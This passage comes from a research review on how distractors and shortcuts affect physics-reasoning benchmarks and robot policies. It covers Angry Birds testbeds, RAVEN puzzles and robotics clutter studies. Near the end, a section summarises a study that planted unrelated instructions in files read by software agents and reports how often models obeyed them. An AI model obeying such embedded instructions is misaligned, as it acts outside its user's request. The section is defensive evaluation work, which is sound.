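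There is no sharp line between a shortcut and physical knowledge. A refined rule counts as knowledge to the extent that it uses the conditions that decide the outcome, and the agent's choice changes when they change. For example, an agent that knows about rolling should stop choosing the round block when a wide gap appears in the surface. Being near the left edge of the picture doesn't decide the outcome, even if it picks out the right block in every training level.

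Pairs of nearly identical tasks can test this directly. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) shows AI models a still picture of a chain reaction involving balls, ramps, seesaws and dominoes, and asks which people in it will die. The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The two pictures in each pair differ in one quantity, such as the height of a ledge, and the difference changes whether one person dies. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with a stone counterweight on the other arm. The ball outweighs a counterweight 1.25 squares wide, bringing the seesaw's spikes down on someone, but the seesaw doesn't move if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide.

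A rule that ignores the changed quantity gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it is right about the deciding person exactly half the time and never gets a whole pair right. Ferrara also made the obvious guess, that everyone except the person pushing the ball dies, wrong for 731 of the 854 pictures.

Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about the deciding person in at most 75% of the pictures and got both pictures right in at most 40% of the pairs. When Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, the same models were right about that person 80% to 92% of the time. They could use the relevant quantity once they had it, but often failed to work it out themselves.

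This result doesn't show that the models relied on shortcuts. A small change flips the outcome in the paired scenes, so a model can understand that the heavier side of a seesaw goes down and still misjudge which side is heavier. Some quantities in the hints, such as a ball's speed, can't be read from a still picture. The more closely two scenes match, the more the test requires precise calculation. Close matching would suit Phy-Q badly, since its designers kept the need for precision low. A decoy surface in Phy-Q should have a gap that is obviously too wide to cross.

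### When wrong options reveal the right one

Adding wrong answer options can create a shortcut. The best-known case comes from RAVEN, a set of computer-generated visual puzzles that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight candidates. The program that generated the puzzles made the wrong candidates by altering the right one.

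This made the wrong candidates plausible, but it also let a solver find the right answer without looking at the grid. If one candidate has the wrong colour, another the wrong size and another the wrong shape, most candidates still have the right value for each feature. A solver can therefore pick the candidate that has the most common colour, size and shape. Researchers found that neural networks that saw only the eight candidates chose the right one far more often than one time in eight.

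Two repaired versions followed. I-RAVEN builds the candidates so that the competing values of an altered feature are equally common, and a majority vote favours none of them. RAVEN-FAIR makes each new wrong candidate by altering one picked at random from those already in the set, so the right answer is no longer necessarily the one that all the others resemble.

The original design is still in use. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) presents ten kinds of visual puzzle, one modelled on the same intelligence test as RAVEN. Each puzzle has a multiple-choice version with one right answer and four wrong ones that each break exactly one requirement. Medeiros argues that this design prevents models from relying on superficial features.

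In the RAVEN-like puzzles, the distractors seem to create a shortcut. The program cycles through four types of error, which are a wrong shape, colour, rotation or count. If each wrong answer gets a different error, four of the five candidates share the right shape, four share the right colour, and so on. Only the right answer has the majority value for all four features. It also differs from each wrong answer in just one feature, while any two wrong answers differ from each other in two.

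Two of the other puzzles are even easier to solve this way. In one, the task is to decide whether two networks of dots and lines have the same structure, and in the other, whether a tangled loop is really knotted. Both are yes-or-no questions, and the only type of error listed for them is the opposite answer, so with four wrong candidates, the right answer should be the odd one out. A model could find it by comparing the colours of the five candidates, since green and red stand for the two answers.

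These flaws follow from the design as the paper describes it. Medeiros reports no model results, so there is no evidence yet that any model exploits them. They don't affect the other version of the benchmark, in which the model draws the solution without seeing any candidates.

Wrong answers of this kind closely match the right one, so close matching isn't enough to prevent a shortcut. The designer of a physics benchmark could repeat the mistake by copying the working set-up several times and spoiling each copy in a different way, with a gap in one surface, an uphill slope in another and a wall across a third. An agent could then find the target block by picking the one whose surroundings most resemble the others'.

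### Objects placed by a different procedure

In the Angry Birds testbeds, the distractors aren't altered copies of the target block, so a majority vote wouldn't find the target. But RAVEN's more general problem was that its program produced right and wrong answers by different procedures, which left differences that a network could learn. The Angry Birds programs also use different procedures to place the target block and the distractors.

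In Phy-Q, a template's own objects move only within a suitable range, while distractors go to random positions. An agent trained on the template can learn the region where the target block usually stands. Suppose this region covers a tenth of the area where blocks can go, and distractors are equally likely to land anywhere in that area. With four distractors, all reachable, an agent that shoots a block in the usual region would be right 82% of the time, by the same formula as before. An agent that picks at random among all the reachable blocks would be right only 20% of the time.

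Gamage and colleagues' generator varies its layouts more, so position alone is a weaker clue. But it adds platforms under the solution's blocks where they need support, and places distractors only where support already exists. A block with its own platform is therefore more likely to be part of the solution. In Rolling levels, the target block also starts at the left of its surface, while a distractor can be anywhere along one.

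The final check may give agents another clue. The program keeps a level only if the intended shot still works, so distractors will seldom stand between the target block and the pig. The rule "shoot the block with a clear path to the pig" may work well partly because the program discards the levels where it would fail. This clue is less worrying than the others, because a clear path does help a rolling block reach the pig.

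A network that trains on thousands of attempts can also combine several weak clues of this kind.

The repairs to RAVEN suggest a remedy. A program could use a single procedure to put several round blocks on several surfaces, and only then place the pig where just one of them can reach it. Any of the blocks could be the target until the pig is placed, so the agent could not identify the target from the blocks' shapes, supports and positions alone. It would have to work out how each block's path relates to the pig.

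### What clutter costs

Distractors can also lower the score of an agent that understands the physics, by making the target block harder to find or hit.

Research on robots gives an idea of how large the first problem is. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose robot policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In one task, a simulated arm had to lift a particular object from among others. Success fell by more than half when there were five or more distractors near the target, compared with scenes that had none there.

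Guru and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 scenes to see what went wrong. In the more cluttered scenes, the policies more often moved towards or grasped the wrong object, which accounted for almost the whole drop in performance. The task was still possible in these scenes, because the researchers had kept only scenes that a planner with privileged information about the scene could solve.

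The comparison sorts different scenes by the number of nearby objects, so the cluttered scenes may have been harder in other ways. The policies also performed poorly overall, and even the best lifted the right object in only 18% of scenes. Still, a modular planning system that did nearly twice as well also got much worse as clutter increased.

The distractors' appearance can matter as well as their number. *Distracted Robot* (2025) cites a small study in which researchers kept the task the same but replaced the distractors with different objects, or with similar ones of another colour. The robots' success fell by up to 50%.

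Guru and colleagues treat picking out an object in a crowded scene as part of what the benchmark should measure, but in a benchmark for rolling or falling, it is an unwanted difficulty that lowers scores. A designer who adds distractors and sees scores fall can't tell from that alone whether a shortcut has stopped working, because an agent that can't pick out the target block and an agent that follows the unobstructed-block rule both end up shooting at distractors.

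Phy-Q's list of outlines and colours should make objects easier to find than a screenshot does, but it doesn't make them easier to hit. Suppose six different shots at the target block would solve a level from the 2023 generator, and the program then adds distractors that block all but the intended shot. The level still passes the final check. But an agent that correctly works out which block will roll into the pig, then picks one of the six shots at random, now succeeds one time in six.

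An unreachable distractor is the worst choice for a designer because it gives every agent one more object to sort through without changing how well the unobstructed-block rule works.

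## What the Angry Birds tests measured

None of the Angry Birds papers reports how often the unobstructed-block rule solves its levels. Gamage and colleagues came close to measuring this in 2023 with a program that shot at every block except the right one. Other researchers tested whether agents could apply what they had learned to new templates, and how they handled levels designed to trick them.

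### Shooting at the wrong blocks

Gamage and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent could solve a level without the intended chain of events. They generated 480 levels, 30 for each of 16 scenarios, and had a program shoot in turn at every movable block other than the target block. The share of these plays that solve a level is the accidental solvability rate. For a scenario with *N* levels, the formula is

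AS = (1/*N*) Σₙ (1/*P*ₙ) Σₚ *S*ₙₚ

where *P*ₙ is the number of plays on level *n*, and *S*ₙₚ is 1 if play *p* solved that level and 0 if it didn't. Each level gets its own success rate, and the formula averages these rates. If one of four wrong blocks solves the first level and no wrong block solves the second, the rate for the pair is (1/4 + 0)/2, or 12.5%.

The researchers also fired the intended shot at each level, with the generator's final check switched off. They grouped both sets of results by the number of physical interactions in the scenario. A direct-hit level has two interactions, because the bird hits the pig and destroys it. A Rolling level has four, and the longest scenarios combine three movements and have eight.

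| Interactions | Levels | Intended shot works | Accidental solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 100% | 12% |
| 4 | 120 | 91% | 8% |
| 6 | 150 | 87% | 7% |
| 8 | 120 | 82% | 3% |

The low rates of accidental success are good for a designer, because an agent isn't penalized for choosing a distractor if hitting it solves the level. The rates are highest for direct-hit levels, probably because the pig is exposed, so a bird aimed at a distractor can strike the pig on the way or after a bounce.

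In the levels with two and four interactions, every block the program shot at must have been a distractor, because those scenarios need no block other than the target. The 8% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a shot at a distractor works in levels like Rolling. The 1/(1 + *k*) formula for the unobstructed-block rule is exact only if such shots never work. If they work 8% of the time, the rule's success rate rises from 50% to 54% with one reachable distractor, and from 20% to 26% with four. The true figures may be higher, since the 8% includes shots at any distractors that the bird couldn't reach.

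In the longer scenarios, an agent might skip part of the chain by hitting a later block directly, but the results suggest that this seldom works. A level with eight interactions has two later blocks. If it also has four distractors, the program shoots at six blocks, so in any level where at least one of those shots works, its success rate is at least one-sixth. An average success rate of 3% therefore means that at most 18% of the levels had an unintended solution of this kind.

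That estimate depends on the number of blocks, which the paper doesn't give. The same average can also describe different sets of levels. If every level had five wrong blocks, a rate of 8% could mean that 8% of the levels were solvable through any of the five, or that 40% were solvable through only one of them.

A designer can also lower the rate without removing any unintended solutions. Suppose a level has two wrong blocks, one of which sits above the pig and falls on it when hit. The level's rate is 1/2. Adding eight distractors that do nothing when hit cuts the rate to 1/10, but an agent with the rule "shoot the block above the pig" would pass the level with or without them.

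The accidental rate leaves out most of the unobstructed-block rule's successes, because the rule succeeds by picking the target block and the program never shoots at that block. This is the rate's biggest limitation as a measure of shortcuts.

Gamage and colleagues didn't test levels without distractors, and this measure couldn't have provided that comparison for Rolling. A Rolling level without distractors has no wrong block to shoot at, so *P*ₙ would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The test does show that shooting at a distractor in the simpler scenarios rarely solves the level.

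### Learning with distractors and shifted positions

Phy-Q can be used to test what agents learn when a benchmark has both distractors and shifted positions. Xue and colleagues report results for four learning agents, two that receive the scene as a grid of object types and two that receive a screenshot. One agent in each pair has an extra network component for comparing objects, which the researchers hoped would learn relations that also hold in other templates.

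| Agents | New tasks from familiar templates | New templates, same physical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, grid input | about 33% | 12%; 14% with the extra component |
| Learning, screenshot input | about 24% | 10%; 9% with the extra component |
| Bambirds, Eagle's Wing, Datalab | 14% to 15% | almost double the learning agents' rate |

The learning agents' pass rates fell by about three-fifths when the templates changed, whichever input the agents received. The component for comparing objects made little difference.

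The agents trained with distractors and shifted positions throughout, but the rules they learned mostly failed on new templates. The two measures together were therefore not enough to teach these agents the physical rule that a scenario's templates share. People had much less trouble with Phy-Q's tasks. Twenty volunteers, none of them experienced at the game, solved almost all the tasks they tried within five attempts and needed 1.86 attempts on average.

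The heuristic agents' results suggest that the new templates weren't harder across the board, though this is only a partial check. These agents don't train, so their pass rate should change only if the tasks become easier or harder for them. It rose from about 15% to about 20%.

But much of that 20% comes from the two direct-hit scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, an agent that passed all the direct-hit tasks and failed everything else would average 2/15, or 13%. Three of the four learning agents averaged less than that. Even Pig Shooter, which did worse than random play on the other thirteen scenarios, beat the learning agents on the overall average. Without the direct-hit scenarios, Eagle's Wing passed 11.4% of the tasks and Bambirds 10.2%.

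The paper's text doesn't give the learning agents' averages without the direct-hit scenarios. But two of those agents got a higher Phy-Q score than Datalab, and that score excludes those scenarios. A good part of the heuristic agents' lead on new templates comes from aiming straight at pigs, so the lead is weak evidence that their rules about rolling or falling transfer better.

The learning agents beat random play on new templates, so something seems to have carried over from training, though it may not have been physics. These agents always fire with the slingshot at full stretch, while the random agent also picks how far to pull it. A random agent that always used full stretch would have been a fairer comparison.

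### Other reasons for the fall

An agent can fail on new templates because the training templates taught it the wrong rule. In one of the two relative height templates used for training, the agent must topple a square block that stands on the taller of two supports. In the other, it must bounce the bird into the tallest block to start a row of dominoes. Both fit the rule "go for the tall one". That rule also works in one of the two test templates, but in the other the agent must choose the square on the shorter support.

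The relative width scenario has a similar reversal. In one training template only the lower opening is wide enough for the bird, but in one test template only the higher opening is, so an agent that learned to aim low will fail there.

The cross-template test works as intended in these cases, since it exposes rules based on height or position. Randomly placed distractors could hardly have stopped an agent from learning those rules, because the taller support would still always be the right one in training. To prevent this, a designer would need training templates in which the taller support is sometimes wrong.

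The learning agents may also have had too little practice. According to the paper, training ran for up to 16 rounds, and in each round ten copies of the agent played a randomly chosen task ten times, for a total of at most 1,600 plays. Xue and colleagues used the same settings for the cross-template test, where the same number of plays had to cover up to four templates instead of one.

In the earlier benchmark Hi-Phy, Xue and colleagues gave a learning agent far more practice, and it still did poorly on new templates. For the within-template test, the agent trained for 30,000 plays, and by the end it passed 67% of its attempts on direct-hit tasks, 66% on rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing, and 52% on the more complex scenarios. For the cross-template test, it trained for 45,000 plays on about half the templates of each scenario. It beat the random agent in all 15 scenarios, but it did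 worse than Eagle's Wing, Datalab and Pig Shooter.

More practice therefore doesn't seem to be enough. But the comparison may favor the heuristic agents, because they had five attempts at each task and the learning agent had one. The paper doesn't make clear whether one success in five counted as a pass. Random play passed 3% to 5% of the tasks, depending on their complexity, so agents rarely solve a Hi-Phy level by luck alone.

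The effect of distractors can't be separated from the effect of shifted positions in Phy-Q or Hi-Phy, because both benchmarks only have tasks that combine the two. Separating them would require training the same agents on four versions of the tasks, with both measures, with each one alone, and with neither. Without the distractors, the agents might have transferred even less, done the same, or scored higher because the target block would have been easier to pick out.

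The human results hint that decoys built into the template may have misled some players. People's pass rate within five attempts was lowest on the relative weight scenario, yet they spent only an average amount of time thinking about it. Xue and colleagues suggest that some players acted on a strategy that looked right at first glance but was wrong. One of this scenario's decoys is the large round block that can't roll far enough to reach the pig. The published results don't show whether the randomly placed distractors fooled anyone.

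### Levels that exploit known strategies

In *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2021) automatically generated levels designed to exploit agents' habits. They criticized most agents for looking for the best next shot instead of planning a sequence. They took six kinds of deception from earlier work by Stephenson and Renz, who had made such levels by hand.

The program first cuts structures out of existing levels. It then shoots at each structure using four tactics borrowed from Angry Birds agents and records what happens. The first three tactics target pigs, explosives, and reachable blocks. The fourth also targets pigs, but triggers the bird's special power at various moments. Finally, the program combines structures so that an obvious plan fails.

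In the non-greedy levels, one structure holds many pigs and is easy to clear, while another holds few and is hard to clear. Each needs a different type of bird, and the birds for the hard structure come first. An agent that attacks the larger group of pigs first wastes the birds it needs for the hard structure.

The levels with explosives come in two versions. In one, blowing up the explosives is the best way to kill the pigs. In the other, the explosives are in a structure with no pigs, next to a structure with pigs. The program supplies only as many birds as are needed to kill the pigs, so an agent that uses one on the explosives in the second version runs out before killing all the pigs.

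These explosives are matched distractors for any agent that follows the rule "shoot the explosives", and the limited supply of birds makes the mistake hard to recover from. The opposite rule, "ignore explosives", fails in the first version. A test that mixes the two versions requires an agent to work out what the explosion would do.

Gamage and colleagues measured how deceptive the levels were by running ten strategies, based on the same four tactics, on 50 levels of each kind. The deceptive score is the average share of strategies that fail, excluding the intended solution. It equals 1 minus the same sort of average used for accidental solvability.

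| Kind of deception | Intended solution works | Deceptive score | Competition agents: handmade minus generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling or falling objects | 82% | 0.91 | +3.4 points |
| Clearing a path | 95% | 0.90 | −1.8 |
| Strength of structures | 90% | 0.89 | −6.7 |
| Non-greedy actions | 81% | 0.95 | +7.6 |
| Timing of a bird's power | 87% | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Explosives | 92% | 0.95 | −9.3 |

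The scores are high partly because of how the program builds the levels. It chooses structures by how they respond to the four tactics, and the researchers then scored the levels with variants of those tactics. The scores show that the program works as its designers intended, but they can't show how the levels would hold up against a rule that nobody had thought of.

An average over ten strategies can also hide a shortcut. A score of 0.90 could mean that each strategy solves a tenth of the levels, or that nine strategies always fail and one solves every level. The score is the same in both cases, although the second is far worse for a benchmark designer.

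One of the four tactics, shooting at reachable blocks, is essentially the unobstructed-block rule. The paper reports only a combined score for the four tactics. A separate score for each would have measured how well the rule works more directly than any other result in these papers.

Some of the levels were also broken. The researchers had switched off the program's validation step to see how often it was needed, and the intended solution failed on 5% to 19% of the levels, depending on the kind of deception. A level that nobody can solve gets a perfect deceptive score, but the effect is small. If the same share of the scored levels was broken and every strategy failed on them, excluding them would lower the scores by at most about 0.02.

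The competition agents Datalab, Eagle's Wing and Bambirds provide a more independent test because their developers didn't write them for this experiment. They played 300 generated levels and 30 handmade ones. The paper plots their solve rates and gives the average difference between the two sets, shown in the last column of the table. A positive number means the generated levels were harder.

Gamage and colleagues conclude that the agents behave similarly on both sets, but the handmade sets are too small to provide much evidence either way. With about five levels of each kind and three agents, one more success by one agent moves the average by 6.7 points, and none of the differences is much larger. They also write that the explosives levels were equally difficult in both sets, but their table shows this for the timing levels.

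The competition agents didn't play the same levels with the lures removed, so it's unclear from their failures how often a lure caused the mistake and how often the structure was hard to knock down anyway.

### Language models on the commercial game

The most recent of these results come from DeepPHY, which also tested its 17 models on 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial Angry Birds game. Each model saw a screenshot, a list of the birds and a record of its earlier shots, then chose an angle between 0 and 90 degrees and a launch power.

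| Player | Levels solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert human | 22 of 34 | 64.71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 41.18% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 12 each | 35.29% |
| Random play | 6 | 17.65% |

The best model leads the next three by only two levels. Random play did far better here than on Hi-Phy, so a fair number of these levels can be solved by luck. Most of the levels supply several birds, which gives a careless player several chances.

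Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes succeeded with a direct hit on an exposed pig but struggled to bring down structures through chain reactions. Many of the models' successes may therefore have needed only Pig Shooter's rule. The researchers could have tested this by running Pig Shooter on the same 34 levels, but their only automatic baseline was random play.

They also argue that the models' successful solutions were often decent. The game awards up to three stars for a solved level, and some models averaged more stars per solved level than the human player's 2.0. But random play averaged 2.33, higher than any model's average. Average stars probably depend mostly on which levels a player solves. A player who solves only the easy levels can average more stars than one who also solves hard levels with low scores.

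DeepPHY provides little evidence about distractors. Its levels come from a commercial game, and the researchers did not add or remove objects. A structure with dozens of blocks has many wrong targets, but there is no simpler version to compare it with.

The scores also don't show how the models of late 2026 would do, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The version that Xu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 repeats the same Angry Birds results.

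## Comparisons with and without distractors in robotics and simulation

Robotics researchers compare the same tasks with and without distractors, which the Angry Birds papers never do. The researchers want to know whether a robot policy that works on a tidy table also works on a messy one.

Adding distractors only at test time shows researchers whether a trained policy depended on an uncluttered scene. Adding them to the training scenes may change what the policy learns, and a designer who hopes distractors will stop agents from learning the unobstructed-block rule relies on this effect.

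### Training with and without clutter

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) directly test the effect of training with distractors in *RoboPRO*. Their simulated two-armed robot performs 80 household tasks, such as taking an apple out of a sink. For each task, they generated 100 demonstrations in clean scenes, which held only furniture and the objects the task needs, and 100 in scenes with 6 to 15 extra objects. They trained π0.5, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, on different mixtures of the clean and cluttered demonstrations and tested each version in both kinds of scene.

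| Training scenes | Demonstrations | Success in clean scenes | Success in cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71% | 24% |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 67% | 55% |
| Half of each | 8,000 | 78% | 50% |
| All of both | 16,000 | 79% | 51% |

The test used 12 tasks of medium difficulty, with 20 runs per task in each kind of scene. Each percentage is based on 240 runs, so a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance. Training only in cluttered scenes made no clear difference in clean scenes, but it more than doubled the success rate in cluttered ones.

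If Li and colleagues had tested only in clean scenes, the first two policies would have looked about equally good. Rolling levels without distractors can hide differences between agents in the same way.

It's harder to say what the policy learned from the clutter. The cluttered demonstrations had different movements as well as extra objects, because the planning program that generated them steered the arm around obstacles. The policy trained only in clean scenes had no examples of this, so it may have identified the right object but hit something while reaching for it.

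Collisions were common even for the π0.5 version trained on all 16,000 demonstrations, which disturbed an object it should have left alone in 27% of cluttered runs across the 80 tasks, compared with 3% of clean runs. To measure how much of the benefit came from learning to avoid obstacles, researchers could train another version with the extra objects off to one side, where they wouldn't change the arm's movements.

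That version would also be closer to Angry Birds, where the intended shot still works when distractors are added, so an agent only has to learn which object to choose. Part of the gain in RoboPRO therefore has no counterpart in Angry Birds.

Another training experiment suggests that it matters how closely the training examples match each other. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household agent to avoid hazards, such as wiping a running fan with a wet paper towel. One version of the agent learned from pairs of complete runs, one safe and one unsafe. Another learned from pairs of actions available to it at the same moment in the same run.

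Before training, the agent completed 1 of 32 test tasks safely. It completed none safely after training on pairs of complete runs, and 9 after training on matched actions. It is hard to tell from two complete runs which of their many differences made one of them safe, while matched actions have only one difference to learn from.

The advantage over simpler training was small, though. An agent that only imitated the safe actions completed 7 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved version of each agent to report. They also varied the actions, not the objects in the scene. The result is a reason to try training physics agents on pairs of levels that differ only in what decides the outcome, but it doesn't show that this would work.

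### Adding objects only at test time

In *SIR*, Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, then added 3 to 9 unfamiliar objects to the scenes. One policy used camera images. The others used a scene graph, which represents each object in view separately, by its position and a small picture of it. Some of the graph policies used every object, while others learned to discard most of them before choosing a movement.

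| Policy | Success without added objects | Success with added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Graph with every object | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Graph with objects above a set score | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Graph with a fixed number of objects (TopK) | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Graph with objects chosen with guidance from the instruction (SIR) | 19.5% | 19.2% |

The image policy lost 3.3 points, more than a fifth of its successes. Three of the four graph policies barely changed, but TopK lost almost as much as the image policy, so a list of separate objects doesn't guarantee robustness. Discarding irrelevant objects doesn't seem to explain robustness either, since the policy that kept every object did well.

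The simulator also gave the graph policies the exact outline of every object, an advantage a real robot wouldn't have. When Mattes and colleagues instead used outlines estimated by a detection program, success fell to between 12% and 13% for the policies that kept every object, below the image policy's 14.8%. Those policies had trained on exact outlines, so part of the fall may come from switching to estimated ones. Phy-Q can also supply exact outlines, so the graph results are the more relevant ones for agents that use them.

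In *StageCraft*, Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in reverse, by removing objects. They trained two policies on a real robot arm, without distractors, to stack cups, serve bread on a plate and put a block in a bowl. They then added one to five unfamiliar objects, some of which got in the arm's way. A vision-language model selected which objects to remove, based on ten earlier attempts, and the robot cleared them before the policy started.

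Clearing the scene raised success by 40 points on average over the three tasks. Because the task and the policy stayed the same, this is better evidence that the objects caused the failures than a comparison of different scenes would be. But the experiment doesn't distinguish failures where objects confused the policy from failures where they blocked the arm.

The system also picked up a false pattern of its own. All ten example attempts included a grey bin for the discarded objects. The bin had not been there when the policies were trained, but the vision-language model consistently classed it as something the task needed. The bin appeared in every example, as a necessary object would, and the model had no examples without it to correct the mistake.

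A simulated experiment from the same paper shows how much the effect of distractors depends on the policy. Pangaonkar and colleagues trained two policies to pick up a red cup, one on 50 demonstrations and the other on 250.

| Test | 50 demonstrations | 250 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 78% | 95% |
| Three distractors | 0% | 85% |
| Three distractors, after the system removed objects | 66% | 98% |

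The two policies were 17 points apart without distractors and 85 points apart with three, so adding distractors exposed a large difference that the clean test mostly missed. This doesn't show what caused the difference, because a policy could fail this way by learning a poor rule or by learning a good rule badly.

In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues found that most of the drop in success had already occurred with six distractors, the smallest number they tested, and that success changed little between 6 and 15. If a policy picked an object at random, its chance of picking the right one would fall from 1 in 7 to 1 in 16 over that range, so random choice doesn't explain these failures.

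Li and colleagues also found that clutter lowered the scores of the three policies they tested by between 9 and 13 points. Rewording the instruction in unfamiliar ways lowered them by 6 to 8 points, while blur, altered lighting and small shifts of the image did not lower them. Replacing the usual obstacles with unfamiliar ones made almost no difference. These policies therefore seem to have had more trouble with objects being in the way than with what the objects looked like.

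### Robust policies that may ignore the target

A policy may lose little performance when distractors are added because it doesn't use information about any objects. This seems to have happened in the SIR experiments. Mattes and colleagues could spot it because their graph policies discard objects before choosing a movement, and only details of the remaining objects reach the part of the policy that controls the arm.

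In the drawer-closing task, the TopK policy succeeded 81% of the time but kept the drawer in its graph only 11% of the time. It regularly kept the oven, the microwave and a window. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the policy was exploiting accidental patterns in its training data.

The SIR policy did something similar when closing a cabinet or microwave door. It kept almost nothing except the robot's base and gripper, yet it succeeded about 65% of the time, more often than the TopK policy, which usually kept the door. The researchers think the door's position varied so little that the policy could succeed by repeating one movement.

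Distractors did not expose the drawer shortcut. TopK's average success rate across the two drawer tasks was 45.0% without distractors and 44.75% with them. Most of those successes must have come from closing drawers, because the policy opened them only 8.5% of the time without distractors. This result is expected of a policy that repeats a movement, since an extra object on the counter affects such a policy only if the object gets in the way.

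On the door tasks, success fell for every policy, with SIR dropping from 30% to 23%. The paper doesn't break these results down by task, so it's unclear whether closing a single door became harder. The added objects may have blocked the arm.

Another possible explanation is that the policy could still see part of the missing drawer or door. Each object in the graph comes with a picture cropped from the camera image, and the picture of the robot's gripper may include part of the door behind it. Moving the drawer or door would settle the question, because a policy that repeats one movement would then miss. Even with this doubt, the drawer result is a reason not to treat robustness to distractors as evidence that a policy uses the right object.

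The same caution applies to an Angry Birds agent that repeats a release angle, since distractors don't disturb its shot either.

### Choosing and placing the added objects

Whether distractors expose a rule depends on how researchers choose and place them. RoboPRO places them in the space the arm swept through during a clean demonstration. A policy that repeats the demonstrated movement will hit something, so to succeed it must find another way to the target. Placing distractors this way could expose the suspected door-closing shortcut.

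Angry Birds designers rule out distractors that block the intended shot, but in some levels they could block the lower of the two trajectories to the target block and check that the higher one still solves the level. An agent that had learned to repeat a low release angle would fail those levels.

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) were worried about a different shortcut, in which a policy could ignore its instruction and act on the only object in the scene that the robot can use. An agent could similarly follow the rule "shoot the block" in a level with one block.

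Their program prevents this by including the objects for another training task in every scene. If the instruction is to put an apple in a basket, the program might add a plate, because another training task puts apples on plates. It might then add a tomato, because another task puts tomatoes in baskets. Each added object has to pair with something already in the scene. These are matched distractors, because the scene alone doesn't show which pair the robot should use.

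Wilcox and colleagues also record whether a failed run completed one of the other tasks. They define the language following rate as

*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the share of runs that complete the right task and *D* is the share that complete a wrong one. A policy that fails because it drops things can have a low success rate and a high *L*, while a policy that picks up the wrong things has a low *L*.

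| π0.5 with one arm | Right task (*S*) | *L* | Wrong task (*D*), worked out from *S* and *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training, new scenes | 63% | 88% | about 9% |
| Kinds of object not seen in training | 26% | 44% | about 33% |

When the policy failed on familiar tasks, it usually completed no task at all. With unfamiliar objects, it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. The success rate alone would have shown that the policy got worse, but not that it was choosing the wrong objects. It most often confused objects that look similar, such as mistaking an apple for a tomato.

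Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the instructions with random ones from the benchmark, and success dropped substantially. So the policy was relying at least partly on the instructions, which suggests that the shortcut they feared is closed. But the distractors may not be what closed it, because the researchers didn't train a policy on scenes without them. Such a policy might also have learned to follow instructions, since it would have trained on 70 different tasks.

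They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, which controlled two arms. It had no training on the benchmark, so it couldn't have learned any patterns in the training scenes. It completed 52% of the tasks with unfamiliar kinds of object, twice as many as the best of the trained policies. On tasks that those policies had trained on, it completed 41%, against 69% for the best of them.

Lee and colleagues added objects in a third way when testing their household agent. Their program adds one object to a scene without changing the goal or the safety requirements. The object is harmless in one version, such as a bowl, and hazardous in the other, such as a carving knife or a power strip. A vase is on both the harmless and hazardous lists because it is harmless in some places but dangerous near a heat source.

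This design could separate the effect of the hazard from the effect of adding any object. Both versions add the same amount of clutter, so if an agent does worse only with the hazard, the cause is something about the hazard itself. A designer of Rolling levels could do the same by putting a square block in one copy of a level and a round block in the same place in another. An agent that follows the rule "shoot the round one" would have trouble only with the round block.

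Lee and colleagues don't report the two versions separately, so their results can't show either effect. The test set also contains an odd number of scenes (147), so at least one has no partner. Their scores can't be used as a comparison with and without distractors either. The untrained agent completed 90% of the tasks with an added object and 66% of the original tasks, more likely because the two test sets contain different tasks than because the added objects helped.

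| Study | Added objects | Rule that they could expose | Possible version for Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Obstacles where the arm usually moves | Repeat the movement from training | An obstacle on the usual path to the target block |
| Wilcox and colleagues | Objects that fit another task from training | Act on the only usable object | A second reachable round block |
| Lee and colleagues | A harmless or a hazardous object | Choose by a feature that only one of the two objects has | A square or a round block in the same place |

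### Distracting instructions for software agents

Distractors can also be text. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer. For each of 89 existing tasks, they removed a necessary piece of information from the user's request and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a program file, next to an unrelated instruction. That instruction might be to create a harmless marker file.

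An agent can't do well by either obeying or ignoring everything it reads. The two versions of the explosives levels for Angry Birds rely on the same idea.

| Agent's model | Solved the task after seeing the necessary information | Ignored the unrelated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% |

The first column counts only tasks that the model could solve with the full original request. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results still show why a pass rate can be misleading. GPT-5.5 solved 62% of the altered tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, but GPT-5.5 followed the unrelated instruction in most of the runs where it encountered one. This didn't lower its pass rate, because the researchers had made sure the extra work never interfered with the task.

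Mavali and colleagues also tested six defences meant to stop agents from obeying instructions in files. The defences reduced obedience to the unrelated instruction, but mostly also stopped agents from using the information they needed. A physics agent that learned to avoid any block that looks like a distractor could have a similar problem, because in some levels such a block would be the target.

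This kind of mistake can also go undetected in Angry Birds when an agent has more birds than it needs. The agent can waste one on a distractor, hit the target block with the next, and still pass. Recording which object each shot hits would reveal the mistake, just as Mavali and colleagues detected the unrelated work by looking for the files it left behind.

### What carries over to physics puzzles

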